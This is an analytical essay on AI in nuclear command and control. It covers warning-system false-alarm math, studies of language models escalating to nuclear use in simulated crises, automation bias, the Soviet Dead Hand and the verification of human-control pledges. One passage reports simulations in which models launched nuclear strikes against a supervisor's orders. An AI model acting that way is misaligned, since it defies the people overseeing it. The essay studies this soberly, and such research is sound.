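chance of attack after an alert = (detection rate × prior) ÷ (detection rate × prior + false-alarm rate × (1 − prior))

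Suppose that in calm times the prior probability of an attack on any given day is one in a million. Over a billion such days there would be 1,000 attacks, and the system would detect 990 of them. It would also give about a million false alarms, so only about 0.1% of its alerts would be real. Now suppose a crisis raises the daily probability to 1%. Over 10,000 such days there would be 100 attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them. It would also give about ten false alarms on the 9,900 days without an attack, so about 91% of its alerts would be real.

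Given the same alert from the same sensors and software, a President who would launch only if he thought an attack more likely than not would hold back in calm times and launch in a crisis.

The next table gives the result for other priors. It also covers a system with a tenth as many false alarms, and a pair of separate systems, such as satellites and radar, that both give an alert. Each system in the pair has the original error rates.

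| Chance of an attack that day, before any alert | After an alert from the original system | After an alert from the better system | After alerts from two independent systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 49% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 9% | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 50% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 91% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 99% | 99.99% |

Cutting the false alarm rate to a tenth has the same effect on the odds that a warning is real as raising the prior odds of an attack tenfold, so an error in the prior can cancel the gains from years of engineering. The prior is also harder to estimate. Engineers can count false alarms, but no country has ever launched a nuclear attack on the United States, so the prior is always a matter of judgment.

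If a screen reads "91% chance of attack", that number depends on an assumption about how serious the crisis is, and so how likely an attack was before the alert. A programmer might have set the crisis level months earlier, or a machine-learning model might have inferred it from intelligence reports. With a prior probability of one in 10,000, the same alert would have appeared as 9%. The President's approval may not correct the assumption, especially if nobody tells him that the number depends on it.

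A different display could show that an alert is 990 times as likely on a day with an attack as on a quiet day, and leave the President and his advisers to judge how likely an attack was before the alert. Petrov made a similar judgment in 1983 when he reasoned that the United States was unlikely to start a war with five missiles. But people often ignore this prior probability when they interpret a test result. A tired President who heard that the system detects 99% of attacks might take an alert to mean a 99% chance of an attack.

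The last column of the table shows why the Pentagon wants two kinds of sensor, but its figures are valid only if the two systems fail for unrelated reasons. If the same software processes both the satellite and the radar data, a fault in it can cause false alarms in both. If such faults cause a tenth of each system's false alarms, the chance of a real attack after two alerts falls from 49% to about 1%, given a prior of one in a million, though the President would still see two confirmations. AI that combines data from many sensors could create this problem while making the display clearer.

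### Language models in simulated crises

A language model could also shape what the President sees by drafting his options or summarizing the arguments for them. Researchers have studied what such models recommend in invented crises.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three AI models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all. In every turn, both players chose at the same time from about 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

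At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Claude did so in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two games, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser action, and a random accident built into the game turned it into all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

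The rules explain part of this. In each turn, the side that took the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the difference between the two sides' actions, and using nuclear weapons against conventional forces brought a further advantage. A side that gained enough territory won. The accidents could only raise the level of violence, and they affected 5% to 15% of nuclear-level actions. Payne's rate of all-out war for GPT-5.2 includes the two accidents, so his rates of tactical use may include accidents too.

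The prompts pushed in the same direction. One leader's profile described him as unpredictable and tolerant of risk, and some scenarios included the line "this opportunity may not come again", which Claude cited as a reason to press its advantage. Payne replies that each model played both sides and that the three behaved very differently under identical instructions. This is good evidence that the models differ, but it doesn't show that any of them would recommend nuclear use as often without those rules.

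A much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found far less nuclear use. The project, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, varied the country and wording in 151 scenarios to make 9,514 prompts. Half of the scenarios concerned escalation in a crisis, and the rest concerned the spread or limitation of nuclear weapons. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models had to choose between not escalating and threatening or using conventional or nuclear force. Every model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers. The share of answers choosing either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models.

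The 2% and 95% results are closer than they look, because Jensen and colleagues measured the share of answers that chose nuclear use, while Payne measured the share of games that included it. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two players together made about 31 choices per game. If each choice independently had a 1.9% chance of nuclear use, about 45% of games would include it. Differences in rules, prompts and model versions, along with the pressure of a long contest, probably account for most of the remaining gap.

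Neither study shows much about advice to a President. Payne's models acted as the President, and nobody reviewed their choices before they took effect. In practice, planners, lawyers and the STRATCOM commander would read a model's draft first, and the President could reject whatever reached him. He might also accept a nuclear threat that nobody would have proposed without the model. A study of models alone can't show which is more likely. Researchers would have to give some officers the model's advice and others none, then compare their choices. Jensen and colleagues list this kind of work as still to be done and warn that their multiple-choice test does not approximate real use.

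Both studies also lack a human baseline, so it is unclear whether 2% or 95% is high. Jensen and colleagues cite one earlier comparison, by Lamparth and others, which found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China conflict without nuclear options. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes simulations by Xu and others in which models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. That result matters much more for systems that can launch weapons than for those that draft memos.

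The models' inconsistency is the finding that applies best to advice. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, all five answers to the same escalation prompt agreed only 43% of the time. In 24% of cases, a model's five answers to one prompt mixed nuclear and non-nuclear choices. An aide who asked once would have no sign that a second answer might differ. Adding one sentence saying the state's survival was in danger and another raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike increased the share of nuclear answers by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM. Whoever wrote the question would therefore have some influence over the options, perhaps without knowing it.

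Deadlines may matter even more. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a time limit and in every game with one. The two groups also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not be the only cause. Still, an official who found a model restrained on unhurried planning questions would have learned little about how it would answer during a missile attack.

### What the President expects of the machine

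The 2024 framework told agencies to guard against automation bias, which takes two forms: acting on a machine's wrong advice, and failing to act because the machine gave no warning. The opposite error, rejecting a machine's correct advice, is called algorithm aversion.

People have died both when crews relied on an automated system that was wrong and when they overrode one that was right. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, cite two 2003 accidents involving the Patriot air defense system that together killed three people. An automated aid made an error, and the crews' established practice was to rely on the automatic settings. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under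 extreme stress, overrode it.

Horowitz and Kahn tested how readily people change their minds on a machine's advice. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by the shape of the wings and tail, practiced five times, and then identified ten more aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. After most answers, they received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and decided at random whether its advice was right.

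People who knew least about AI had about a 20% chance of switching their answer after its advice, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. The differences are modest, though, and switching was not necessarily a mistake, since the advice was sometimes right. Participants also switched about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, when they had less time or more of the aircraft was hidden. That was partly sensible, because they could see less for themselves.

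Military training might change these results. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared their results with those of 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from the earlier survey. The researchers examined the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the AI's advice.

| | West Point cadets | Similar members of the public |
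|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all AI trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, when the advice was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8% | 18% |
| Did not follow correct AI advice, as a share of all AI trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The second row is the more useful measure of risk because it covers only cases where the advice was wrong. In those cases, cadets followed the advice about one time in twelve.

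The third row probably overstates distrust of AI. It is based on 516 trials for the cadets, almost exactly the number one would expect if it covered all of their easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which a cadet had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The researchers caution that this measure cannot distinguish distrust from confidence in one's first answer.

Kahn and colleagues see the results as evidence that officers can learn to use AI with appropriate caution. The results count against the claim that soldiers will accept whatever a screen shows them. But the cadets had taken an Army course of study, scored higher than the public on knowledge of AI, and took the test three years later. The experiment can't show which of these differences mattered. The cadets were also students aged 21 to 26 answering a survey, and most warning officers and all Presidents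 are older.

The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign of good judgment, and outside the experiment it would be, since a tested system should be more reliable. But the researchers had randomized whether the advice was right, so the description had no bearing on its accuracy. Even careful people can therefore rely on a system because of its reputation, and every system near a nuclear warning center would have passed extensive testing.

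A long record of accuracy may make an automated aid more dangerous. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation errors with constantly accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. If a nuclear warning system had been right every day for ten years, its operators would learn not to doubt it, and they would see nothing unusual on the day it failed.

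Adding officers helps less than it might seem, because officers who look at the same display and have heard the same account of how well it works will tend to make the same mistake. If three officers each had an 8% chance of accepting a wrong alert, and their errors were independent, all three would accept about one in 2,000 wrong alerts. If they tend to make the same mistakes, all three would accept wrong alerts more often than that.

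The aircraft test did not cover failures to act when the machine gives no warning, or a subtler error in which a person misunderstands what information the machine has already used. Suppose the prior probability of an attack is one in 10,000, and software that has combined satellite and radar data reports a 9% chance. The radar crew then telephones the STRATCOM commander to say that its screens show missiles. If he treats the call as independent evidence as strong as the software's report, he will put the chance at 99%, although the software had already counted the radar data. He would be exercising judgment, but a display that listed the software's sources could prevent the error.

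### How long the President has

Public concern about AI and nuclear weapons often centers on speed. The Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025) warns that rapid progress in AI is leaving less time for decisions and raising the risk of miscalculation. AI can shorten the period before a missile attack, when conventional forces are fighting and leaders are judging how dangerous the situation has become. It doesn't affect a missile's flight time, so during an attack it can change only how people use a fixed number of minutes.

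The United States is trying to make conventional war faster. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on joint targeting, the armed forces' procedure for deciding what to attack. It neither announced the revision nor published the text, but Bloomberg News reviewed a copy, and NDTV carried its report in June. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as "human in the loop" systems, in which a human initiates actions, and envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Under the Pentagon's 2012 definitions, this would move people from in the loop to on the loop. The chapter adds that the speed of future warfare, and opponents' progress in AI, "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

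The doctrine also warns the military against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, holds commanders responsible for following the law of war, and says that automation "is not a replacement for human thinking". It calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not provide them.

When asked for comment, a Pentagon official said the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This doesn't contradict the doctrine, because the official was describing present practice and the new chapter is about the future. The department also has room to change its practice, because the official promised a human only for "critical" decisions and the department can decide which ones those are.

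The April revision is not nuclear doctrine, and it is not evidence that the United States plans to let AI start a nuclear attack. The Bloomberg report does not mention nuclear weapons, and the Pentagon's separate surety rules still govern how crews handle and launch them. The proposed statutory ban on AI in nuclear targeting would not apply to most of what the revision describes.

AI could still affect a nuclear decision indirectly. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* describes a future AI with authority to make non-nuclear attacks on satellites that guide conventional weapons. If those satellites also served the other side's nuclear forces, its leaders might think that a nuclear attack was coming. An AI would then have raised the crisis level, even though no AI had any part in nuclear command. In the example above, the same alert meant a 0.1% chance of attack in a calm period and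 a 91% chance in a crisis. An officer who was only monitoring the AI might learn of the satellite attack after the other side did.

### Whether better data would buy time

Supporters of AI in warning systems argue that it would instead give decision-makers more time. A memo by the Federation of American Scientists, though mostly about risks, says AI could do this by processing large volumes of satellite, radar and other intelligence data. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* adds that AI could resolve conflicting signals faster, though it could also produce more false indications of attack in some circumstances.

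The calculation above supports this argument in part. With a prior of one in 10,000, an alert from the better system means a 50% chance of attack, compared with 9% for the original system. A President with the better system would also face a false alarm about once in 27 years instead of once in three, so there would be fewer nights when exhausted people have to decide whether to believe one. Refusing every software improvement would give up these benefits and leave people with older programs that have made mistakes of their own.

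Engineers would have trouble proving the improvement, however. If a system gives no false alarm for a given number of days, statisticians can say with 95% confidence only that its daily false-alarm rate is below about three divided by that number. Showing that the rate was below 0.01% would take about 30,000 days without a false alarm, or 82 years. Engineers can shorten this by testing on individual events, such as rocket launches and fires, and by replaying old recordings. But those recordings would come almost entirely from calm periods, while false alarms matter most in a crisis, when opponents are moving forces and may be jamming sensors. The detection rate is even harder to test because there is no recording of a real nuclear attack.

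Faster warning software could give the President more time to decide or give warning teams more time to check for errors. On Blair's timeline, warning teams take about three minutes to state their confidence, and the President later has about seven minutes to deliberate. Suppose new software reached the same confidence in one minute. If the warning center passed the result on at once and the President joined the call sooner, he would have about nine minutes. If the staff used the full three minutes to look for errors, there would be fewer false alarms, but the President would have no extra time. The two minutes saved could also be split between checking and deliberation.

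The extra minutes would also come at the beginning. Radar cannot detect missiles until they rise above its horizon, and software cannot change that. A President who received the warning two minutes earlier would have only satellite evidence during those minutes. The extra time would help if he used it to question his advisers and wait for the radar, but it would make things worse if he felt ready to decide before the radar data arrived.

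Evidence from conventional war suggests that militaries tend to use the time they save to act faster. Kahn and colleagues describe the Maven Smart System, American software that uses AI to identify targets. An Army corps used it with about 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used it to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Kahn and colleagues call it a key part of how American forces attacked thousands of targets in a short period. Under the April doctrine, AI is likewise expected to "increase the tempo of operations".

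Nuclear warning differs from this because a targeting officer has another target waiting, while a President considering nuclear retaliation has only one decision to make and good reason to take the time available. The supporters' argument is therefore stronger for nuclear warning than the experience with Maven suggests. But it depends on whether people choose, before any crisis, to use faster software to give the President longer to deliberate or to have officers expect an answer sooner. A country that feared losing its missiles on the ground would be tempted to expect the answer sooner.

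The Federation of American Scientists memo proposes testing such systems with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, as they would be in use. These tests would measure, as the cadet experiment could not, how often people reject a machine's warning when they have the authority to do so, some reason to doubt it and a few minutes left.

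## Why a state might automate a launch, and whether the promise costs anything

A promise to keep humans in charge gives up nothing if no government wants a machine to decide. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* comes close to this view. It finds "no serious proposal" for letting a computer make the launch decision and treats talk of giving the launch codes to a chatbot as a caricature. Leaders also rarely give power away. If this view is complete, Biden and Xi gave up nothing they wanted when they made the promise in Lima.

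Soviet engineers designed a system to launch missiles if nobody was left to order it, Eisenhower authorized commanders to use nuclear weapons without his approval, and in 2019 two American specialists suggested an automated system based on AI. All were responding to the fear that an attack would kill the people who could order a reply.

### The case for an automatic reply

The argument has three premises:

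- A surprise attack could kill a country's leaders, or cut them off, before they order retaliation. Strategists call this decapitation.
- A rival who expects decapitation to prevent retaliation has a reason to attack.
- An automatic reply removes that reason, because killing the leaders no longer prevents retaliation.

Leaders are vulnerable. Hoffman, in *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race*, writes that Soviet leaders from Brezhnev onwards feared that American missiles could kill them within minutes. Vitalii Kataev, a Communist Party official interviewed for the Pentagon study *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), believed that the American Pershing II missiles in Europe could only be meant for the leadership in Moscow, because they could not reach most Soviet missiles. But killing leaders prevents a reply only if nobody else can order one. Blair (1993),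 in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, reported that the American and Russian militaries each held all the codes needed to order an all-out attack without their presidents.

The temptation to attack depends on how sure the attacker is. An attack looks worthwhile only if

chance of no reply × gain > chance of a reply × loss

If the loss is 99 times the gain, the attacker must be more than 99% sure of no reply, and no sensible planner could be that sure while American submarines are at sea. In a crisis, a leader who is convinced that the other side will attack anyway has much less to lose by going first. If the loss only equaled the gain, being a little over 50% sure would be enough. Decapitation is therefore a serious temptation mainly when war already looks likely.

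The same fear affects the country that expects to lose its leaders. Viktor Surikov, who had worked on Soviet missiles for over 30 years, told Hines that the basic Soviet posture was to strike first, because informed leaders did not trust their missiles and communications to survive an attack. Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, denied that the Soviet Union ever intended to strike first. If Surikov was right, guaranteed retaliation might have made the Soviet Union less dangerous by giving its leaders a reason to wait.

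Automation can remove a rival's temptation to attack only if the rival knows about the system and believes that it works. It also protects only the launch order, so it is useless if the attack destroys the missiles as well. Its one advantage over a surviving officer is that it would certainly launch, whereas an officer whose country is already in ruins might see no point in killing millions more people. But few governments would risk their country's survival on the hope that an officer would refuse.

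### Perimeter

Within two years of Petrov's decision to treat a missile warning as false, the Soviet Union deployed Perimeter, a system that gave machines a larger part in nuclear war, according to Engadget's *Hitting the Books*. Many people call the system the Dead Hand.

Blair pieced together how the system worked from Russians who had designed and operated it and from American officials who had tracked a test on 13 November 1984. The Soviet military's General Staff sent a radio station near Moscow a message containing part of the codes that unlock the missiles. After that, if the station's instruments detected both a loss of communications with the General Staff and nuclear explosions nearby, it would compose a launch order without further instruction and transmit it to special rockets. In a war, these would fly over the missile fields for about 30 minutes, broadcasting the order to missiles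 that would launch without any action by their crews. In the test, one such rocket relayed the order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a target area in Kamchatka.

The rockets clearly existed, but accounts disagree about what people do once the General Staff has switched the system on.

| Account | The human role after activation |
|---|---|
| Blair, from interviews | A small team carries out mechanical steps, and the rest is automatic |
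| Korobushin, interviewed in 1992 | None: light, radioactivity and blast pressure set it off, and no one has to push a button |
| Surikov, interviewed in 1993 | People must act, because the automatic trigger never went into service |
| IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* | Whoever is on duty in a protected bunker receives the authority to launch |

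Surikov said that he and his staff designed the automatic trigger and that two senior officials approved it, but that Marshal Akhromeev, the Chief of the General Staff, rejected it on Korobushin's advice. Yet Korobushin himself described the trigger to the Americans as working. He may have described a design as if it were in service, or Surikov may not have known what the military did later. Both interviews survive only as summaries written from notes.

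The IEEE Spectrum version would explain some of the confusion. The system checks that someone has switched it on, that a nuclear weapon has hit Soviet soil and that the line to the General Staff is dead. If the line still works and 15 minutes to an hour pass without further signs of attack, the system shuts down. If the line is dead, authority passes to the duty officers. Much of the process is automatic in this version, but a person makes the final decision. This seems the most likely arrangement, though it is far from proven. The officers would have little information beyond what the system gave them, so their control might be mostly nominal.

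According to a Wired article quoted in Warfare Sims' *Perimeter, again*, two Russians familiar with the Soviet Perimeter system said it was meant to restrain their own side. A leader who received an ambiguous warning could switch it on and wait, instead of having to launch at once or risk losing the chance. This also explains why the Soviet Union could keep the system secret, since it could reassure the Soviet leaders who knew about it even though a hidden system cannot deter an enemy.

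Perimeter may still be in use. A former commander of Russia's missile forces has described it as improved and functioning. In November 2020, Vladimir Putin told officials to keep upgrading nuclear command and control "no matter how modern and advanced" it already was (The Moscow Times, 2020). The remarks quoted in the article do not mention Perimeter.

Russia is not a party to the Lima statement. If it were, the officers in the bunker would satisfy the sentence on human control, but Korobushin's version would satisfy it only if switching the system on counted as control. Soviet engineers therefore wanted to build a system whose compliance with a promise like Lima's would have been at least doubtful.

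### Officers in place of a machine

The United States relied mainly on people to address the same fear. Blair described the American arrangement as having "less technical gadgetry but more distribution of launching authority".

Burr (2001) published the instructions that Eisenhower approved in 1959. They let a few top commanders use nuclear weapons without consulting him if, for example, a submarine fired missiles at the United States or Soviet forces launched a major assault on American troops abroad. The authority lasted only until a commander could reach the President or his successor. Eisenhower repeatedly tightened the wording so that nobody would assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". He wanted only six or seven commanders to read the instructions, and thought that delegating to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out".

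The rules let commanders launch on their own authority only in limited circumstances. In 1964 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, summarized them for Lyndon Johnson in a memo that the National Security Archive later obtained. Commanders could act without consulting the President only against military targets, such as incoming bombers, in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas. Otherwise they had to make every effort to reach him consistent with preserving their command. If the Soviet Union attacked the United States and nobody could reach the President, the head of Strategic Air Command was to order an attack on Soviet territory. If it attacked only American forces overseas, commanders could strike those attackers but not the Soviet Union itself.

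Giving officers the authority to launch protects against decapitation, because killing the President would not prevent retaliation. An officer can also telephone a radar site, realize that a power cut explains the silence from Washington, or hold back if the President's successor calls. But delegation increases the number of people who can start a nuclear war, and an officer's judgment can be as wrong as a sensor's reading.

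Written instructions can also be as rigid as a program. Until October 1968, the Furtherance orders required a full nuclear strike even after a conventional or accidental attack, regardless of which country was responsible. Johnson's revision allowed a limited response against the country responsible, and a conventional response to a conventional attack. His adviser Walt Rostow called the old plan "dangerous" (Burr 2012, *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*).

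It is unclear whether any delegation survives. Knight-Boyle traced the last formal delegation to 1992, but Blair presumed in 1993 that the arrangements were still in effect. Unnamed sources told the Los Angeles Times in 1998 that some elements remained (*Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*). Burr wrote in 2012 that the answer was not on the public record.

Neither the American wording nor the Lima sentence rules out delegating launch authority to officers. A government can therefore keep the promise and still guard against a strike that kills its leaders. It gives up only whatever advantage a machine would have over the best human arrangement.

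The United States probably gives up very little by promising to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, because it has submarines at sea and a history of trusting commanders. A government that fears its own generals gives up more. Soviet leaders could use Perimeter to arrange retaliation without giving any commander the power to start a war on an ordinary day, since the General Staff had to switch the system on first.

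### The 2019 proposal

In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), Lowther and McGiffin made the clearest American case for automating a launch. They argued that hypersonic weapons, which can maneuver and fly at more than five times the speed of sound, and cruise missiles that are hard to detect might leave a President at most six minutes to decide. They considered three other remedies: building forces that could survive a first strike, such as missiles on trucks and trains; attacking first on intelligence that an attack is imminent; and placing American missiles close to rivals to push them into arms control.

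Their fourth option was an AI-based command system. The President would choose responses in advance, and the software would detect an attack, select one of them and direct it. They wrote that this would go well beyond Perimeter, because the software would assess the threat and determine the reply. *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) summarized the option as giving AI "control over the launch button".

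Whether this counts as a serious proposal is debatable. Lowther and McGiffin said that the country "may need" such a system, called AI "no panacea", and admitted that it could not learn nuclear war through repeated play, the way a program learns the board game Go. They also wrote that their primary concern was shrinking decision time, not whether the United States built such a system. No administration has publicly adopted the idea. Still, they were in earnest when they described a machine that chooses and orders a nuclear strike.

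O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet*, disputed the threat. A hypersonic glide vehicle, which a long-range missile carries up and releases, is slower over a long route than an ordinary missile warhead, so it gives leaders more time. Russia's nuclear torpedo, Poseidon, could hit ports but not STRATCOM's headquarters in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines have threatened Washington for decades. This last argument is weaker, because a long-standing threat can still be serious.

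The proposed system would not help against a missile that the sensors miss, because the software would depend on the same satellites and radars. It would help only if the sensors saw an attack and the President had too little time to respond. Even then, submarines could retaliate later on a successor's orders.

O'Brien also objected that the data would be unreliable, because rivals would feed American sensors false information before a war and attack satellites and networks once it began. Unlike a Go program, which has the exact position of every piece, a nuclear command system would have to estimate which of its inputs were real or still working. He preferred mobile command posts, an Air Force One that can refuel in flight, or a "letter of last resort" on each missile submarine. British submarines carry such a letter, in which the Prime Minister tells the captain what to do if an attack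 has destroyed the government.

### What an automatic reply would cost

An automatic launch system is worth having only if it prevents more nuclear wars than it starts. Suppose the chance of a decapitating attack is one in 10,000 a year, the system would remove that chance, and an accidental war would be as bad as a deliberate one. The system's chance of launching by mistake must then be less than one in 10,000 a year. By the rule used for warning systems in the previous section, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 years without a false launch. If submarines and delegated officers had already cut the chance of attack to one in 100,000 a year, it would take about 300,000 years.

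Turning on an automated launch system only in a crisis gives it less time to fail, but any failure would then come at the most dangerous time. When Hines asked whether an earthquake could set off the Dead Hand, Korobushin answered that the system was not on, which offers no reassurance about a crisis in which it is. A single nuclear explosion, perhaps from an accident or a limited strike, combined with damaged communications might look much like a decapitation strike. A RAND paper lists a false indication of attack from the Dead Hand as one of three ways an accidental launch could happen.

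An automatic system would also be harder to stop. Eisenhower's commanders lost their authority as soon as they could reach the President. Such a system could include the same rule, but anyone trying to stop it would need the communications whose failure had triggered it.

Automating a launch could also provoke a rival. An article in Air & Space Forces Magazine argues against a "doomsday machine," a device that automatically kills enormous numbers of people, and warns that many people would regard building one as the most provocative act short of an attack. A launch system aimed at one enemy is less extreme, but that enemy might see its activation as preparation for war and try to destroy its sensors and transmitters, which could trigger a launch.

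On these figures, a government with survivable weapons gives up almost nothing by promising not to automate the decision to launch. The objection that a state gives up nothing by making the promise is therefore mostly right for the United States today. It is less convincing for a country whose missiles could not survive an attack or whose leaders have only minutes to respond.

### China and shorter decision times

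For decades China appeared to plan to absorb a nuclear attack and retaliate afterwards. A state with that plan gives up almost nothing by promising human control.

China's posture may be changing. Since 2020, the Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military have said that China is moving towards launch on warning, which later editions call "early warning counterstrike". Under this posture, China would launch its missiles after satellites and radars detected an attack but before the warheads arrived. The reports cite new warning satellites and more than 300 new missile silos. Silos are fixed targets, which gives a leader a reason to launch before they are hit. In 2019 Putin said Russia was helping China build a missile warning system.

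Beijing has not announced such a posture. But its 2015 defense white paper called for better strategic early warning and rapid reaction, and a 2013 book by its Academy of Military Science argued that China could launch once it had confirmed an enemy launch. Chinese strategists can regard this as consistent with never using nuclear weapons first, since the enemy would already have fired.

The Soviet Union had made the same change by the mid-1970s, and Korobushin gave figures for it. Satellites could detect American missiles about 30 minutes before impact, but commanders did not consider the attack confirmed until radar tracked the missiles, about 14 minutes before impact. An order took 13 seconds to reach the launch sites, and the missiles were ready in 60 seconds. That left the leadership nearly 13 minutes to decide after radar confirmation. An early Soviet missile had needed 20 minutes to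 get ready, too long to launch after radar confirmation.

Soviet engineers gained those minutes by automating the steps after the decision. China could do the same without breaking the Lima promise, which covers only the decision. The promise would therefore constrain a government little at first. It would begin to matter once the government had automated everything else and still had too little time, for example against submarine missiles that arrive in 12 minutes. Its leaders would then have to accept losing some of their missiles, delegate authority to officers, or let a machine decide, and the promise rules out only the last option.

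Speed on one side also increases the risk to the other. The Future of Life Institute argues that a country gains time to think if it can analyze information faster than its rival, but that if both compete for speed, neither gains an advantage and each may in effect delegate more decisions to technology. It also warns that better surveillance could expose the mobile launchers China relies on, and so push China to use nuclear weapons earlier in a crisis. If China could launch its missiles within minutes, American planners would have to worry about Chinese false alarms and might want faster warning themselves.

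In 1995, a research rocket launched from Norway set off an alert on the briefcases carried for Russian President Boris Yeltsin, his defense minister and the chief of the General Staff, and they began an emergency conference. The crisis ended after about eight minutes, perhaps two minutes before the deadline for a decision, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control*. If the deadline had been seven minutes, Yeltsin would have had to decide while the alarm still looked real.

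### AI as a guard

AI could also strengthen human control by keeping weapons away from the wrong people. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* gives two examples. The Pentagon continuously evaluates everyone with nuclear duties for signs of unreliability, such as debt, drug use or security violations. AI could search the incoming information and flag cases for human review. It could also help control physical access by recognizing patterns that are hard to fake, such as the way a person walks. These checks on people would add to the coded locks that protect the weapons themselves.

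The vetting tool would still need careful reviewers. Suppose 10 of 10,000 certified people are real risks, and the software flags nine of them along with 1% of everyone else. It would produce about 109 flags, and only about one in twelve would be correct. A commander who suspended everyone on the list would suspend about 100 reliable people, and others might then hide problems they would otherwise have reported. But reviewers would have days to check each case, much longer than a warning officer has. The main limit of vetting is that it can't prevent a mistaken order from a President who has the authority to give it.

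The American wording easily allows such tools. The 2022 sentence does not cover vetting staff or guarding a storage site, because neither is normally critical to informing or executing a President's decision. The 2024 framework would have allowed a tool that adds a check, because it removes nobody, and such a tool is meant to strengthen the safeguards that Section 1638 protects.

The wording matters more when an automated security system can interrupt an order. If a gait-recognition lock kept a relief crew out of a launch center during an alert, it could stop a genuine order from reaching people who could carry it out. The Future of Life Institute also lists automatic responses to cyberattacks among the possible uses of AI in nuclear command. A program that disconnected part of the network in response to a suspected intrusion might cut the line carrying a launch order, or an order to stop.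 Read broadly, the 2022 sentence requires a person to approve that disconnection, while the 2024 clause would have required a person only if one already did the job.

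## Whether a promise of human control can be verified

In Lima, Biden and Xi announced no way to verify each other's promise of human control, meaning no way for either side to get evidence that the other was keeping it. Trump and Xi announced none in Shenzhen either. The Federation of American Scientists memo on AI in nuclear command warns that countries may have no way to verify human control of nuclear weapons.

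Trust does not make up for the lack of verification. In a commentary for CNAS (2022), an analyst who had discussed the risks of military AI with retired Chinese military leaders wrote that neither side trusted the other on this issue. Stokes (2025), a senior fellow at CNAS, suggested that Trump and Xi extend the Lima commitment to other nuclear powers and have their officials work out how to implement and verify it. There is no public sign that officials have begun this work.

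### What an inspector would have to establish

No government has used a nuclear weapon since these promises were made, so an inspector has no such decision to observe and can study only the equipment, rules and training. The evidence needed to verify a promise depends on its wording.

The Lima sentence requires that a person decide. An inspector could start by checking who holds that authority, which is public knowledge in the United States. It is much harder to learn whether that person would have enough time and independent information to make a real decision, because that depends on how the warning software works and what the leader's screen shows.

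US policy requires a person at every critical step. In principle, a government could support its claim to meet this requirement by showing the person at each step, but neither the 2022 review nor the 2024 framework lists the steps. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, found that states broadly agree on human control but have not clearly defined which actions it covers. Some may take it to mean a human in the loop and others a human on the loop.

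Both promises also imply that no automatic mode exists, meaning an arrangement that would let a launch go ahead without the people who normally carry it out. A government could show inspectors a fully staffed command center and a well-trained missile crew while keeping a program that bypassed both. This claim is the hardest to verify because it covers everything the state owns, so inspecting any number of launch centers could not rule out a hidden program elsewhere.

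Software is harder to find than a missile silo, which takes months or years to build and can be photographed by satellites. An instruction to send the launch message if nobody answers for 30 minutes could be a few lines in a program that already sends messages. Engineers could copy those lines to a second site in seconds, so inspectors who found and deleted one copy could not be sure it was the only one.

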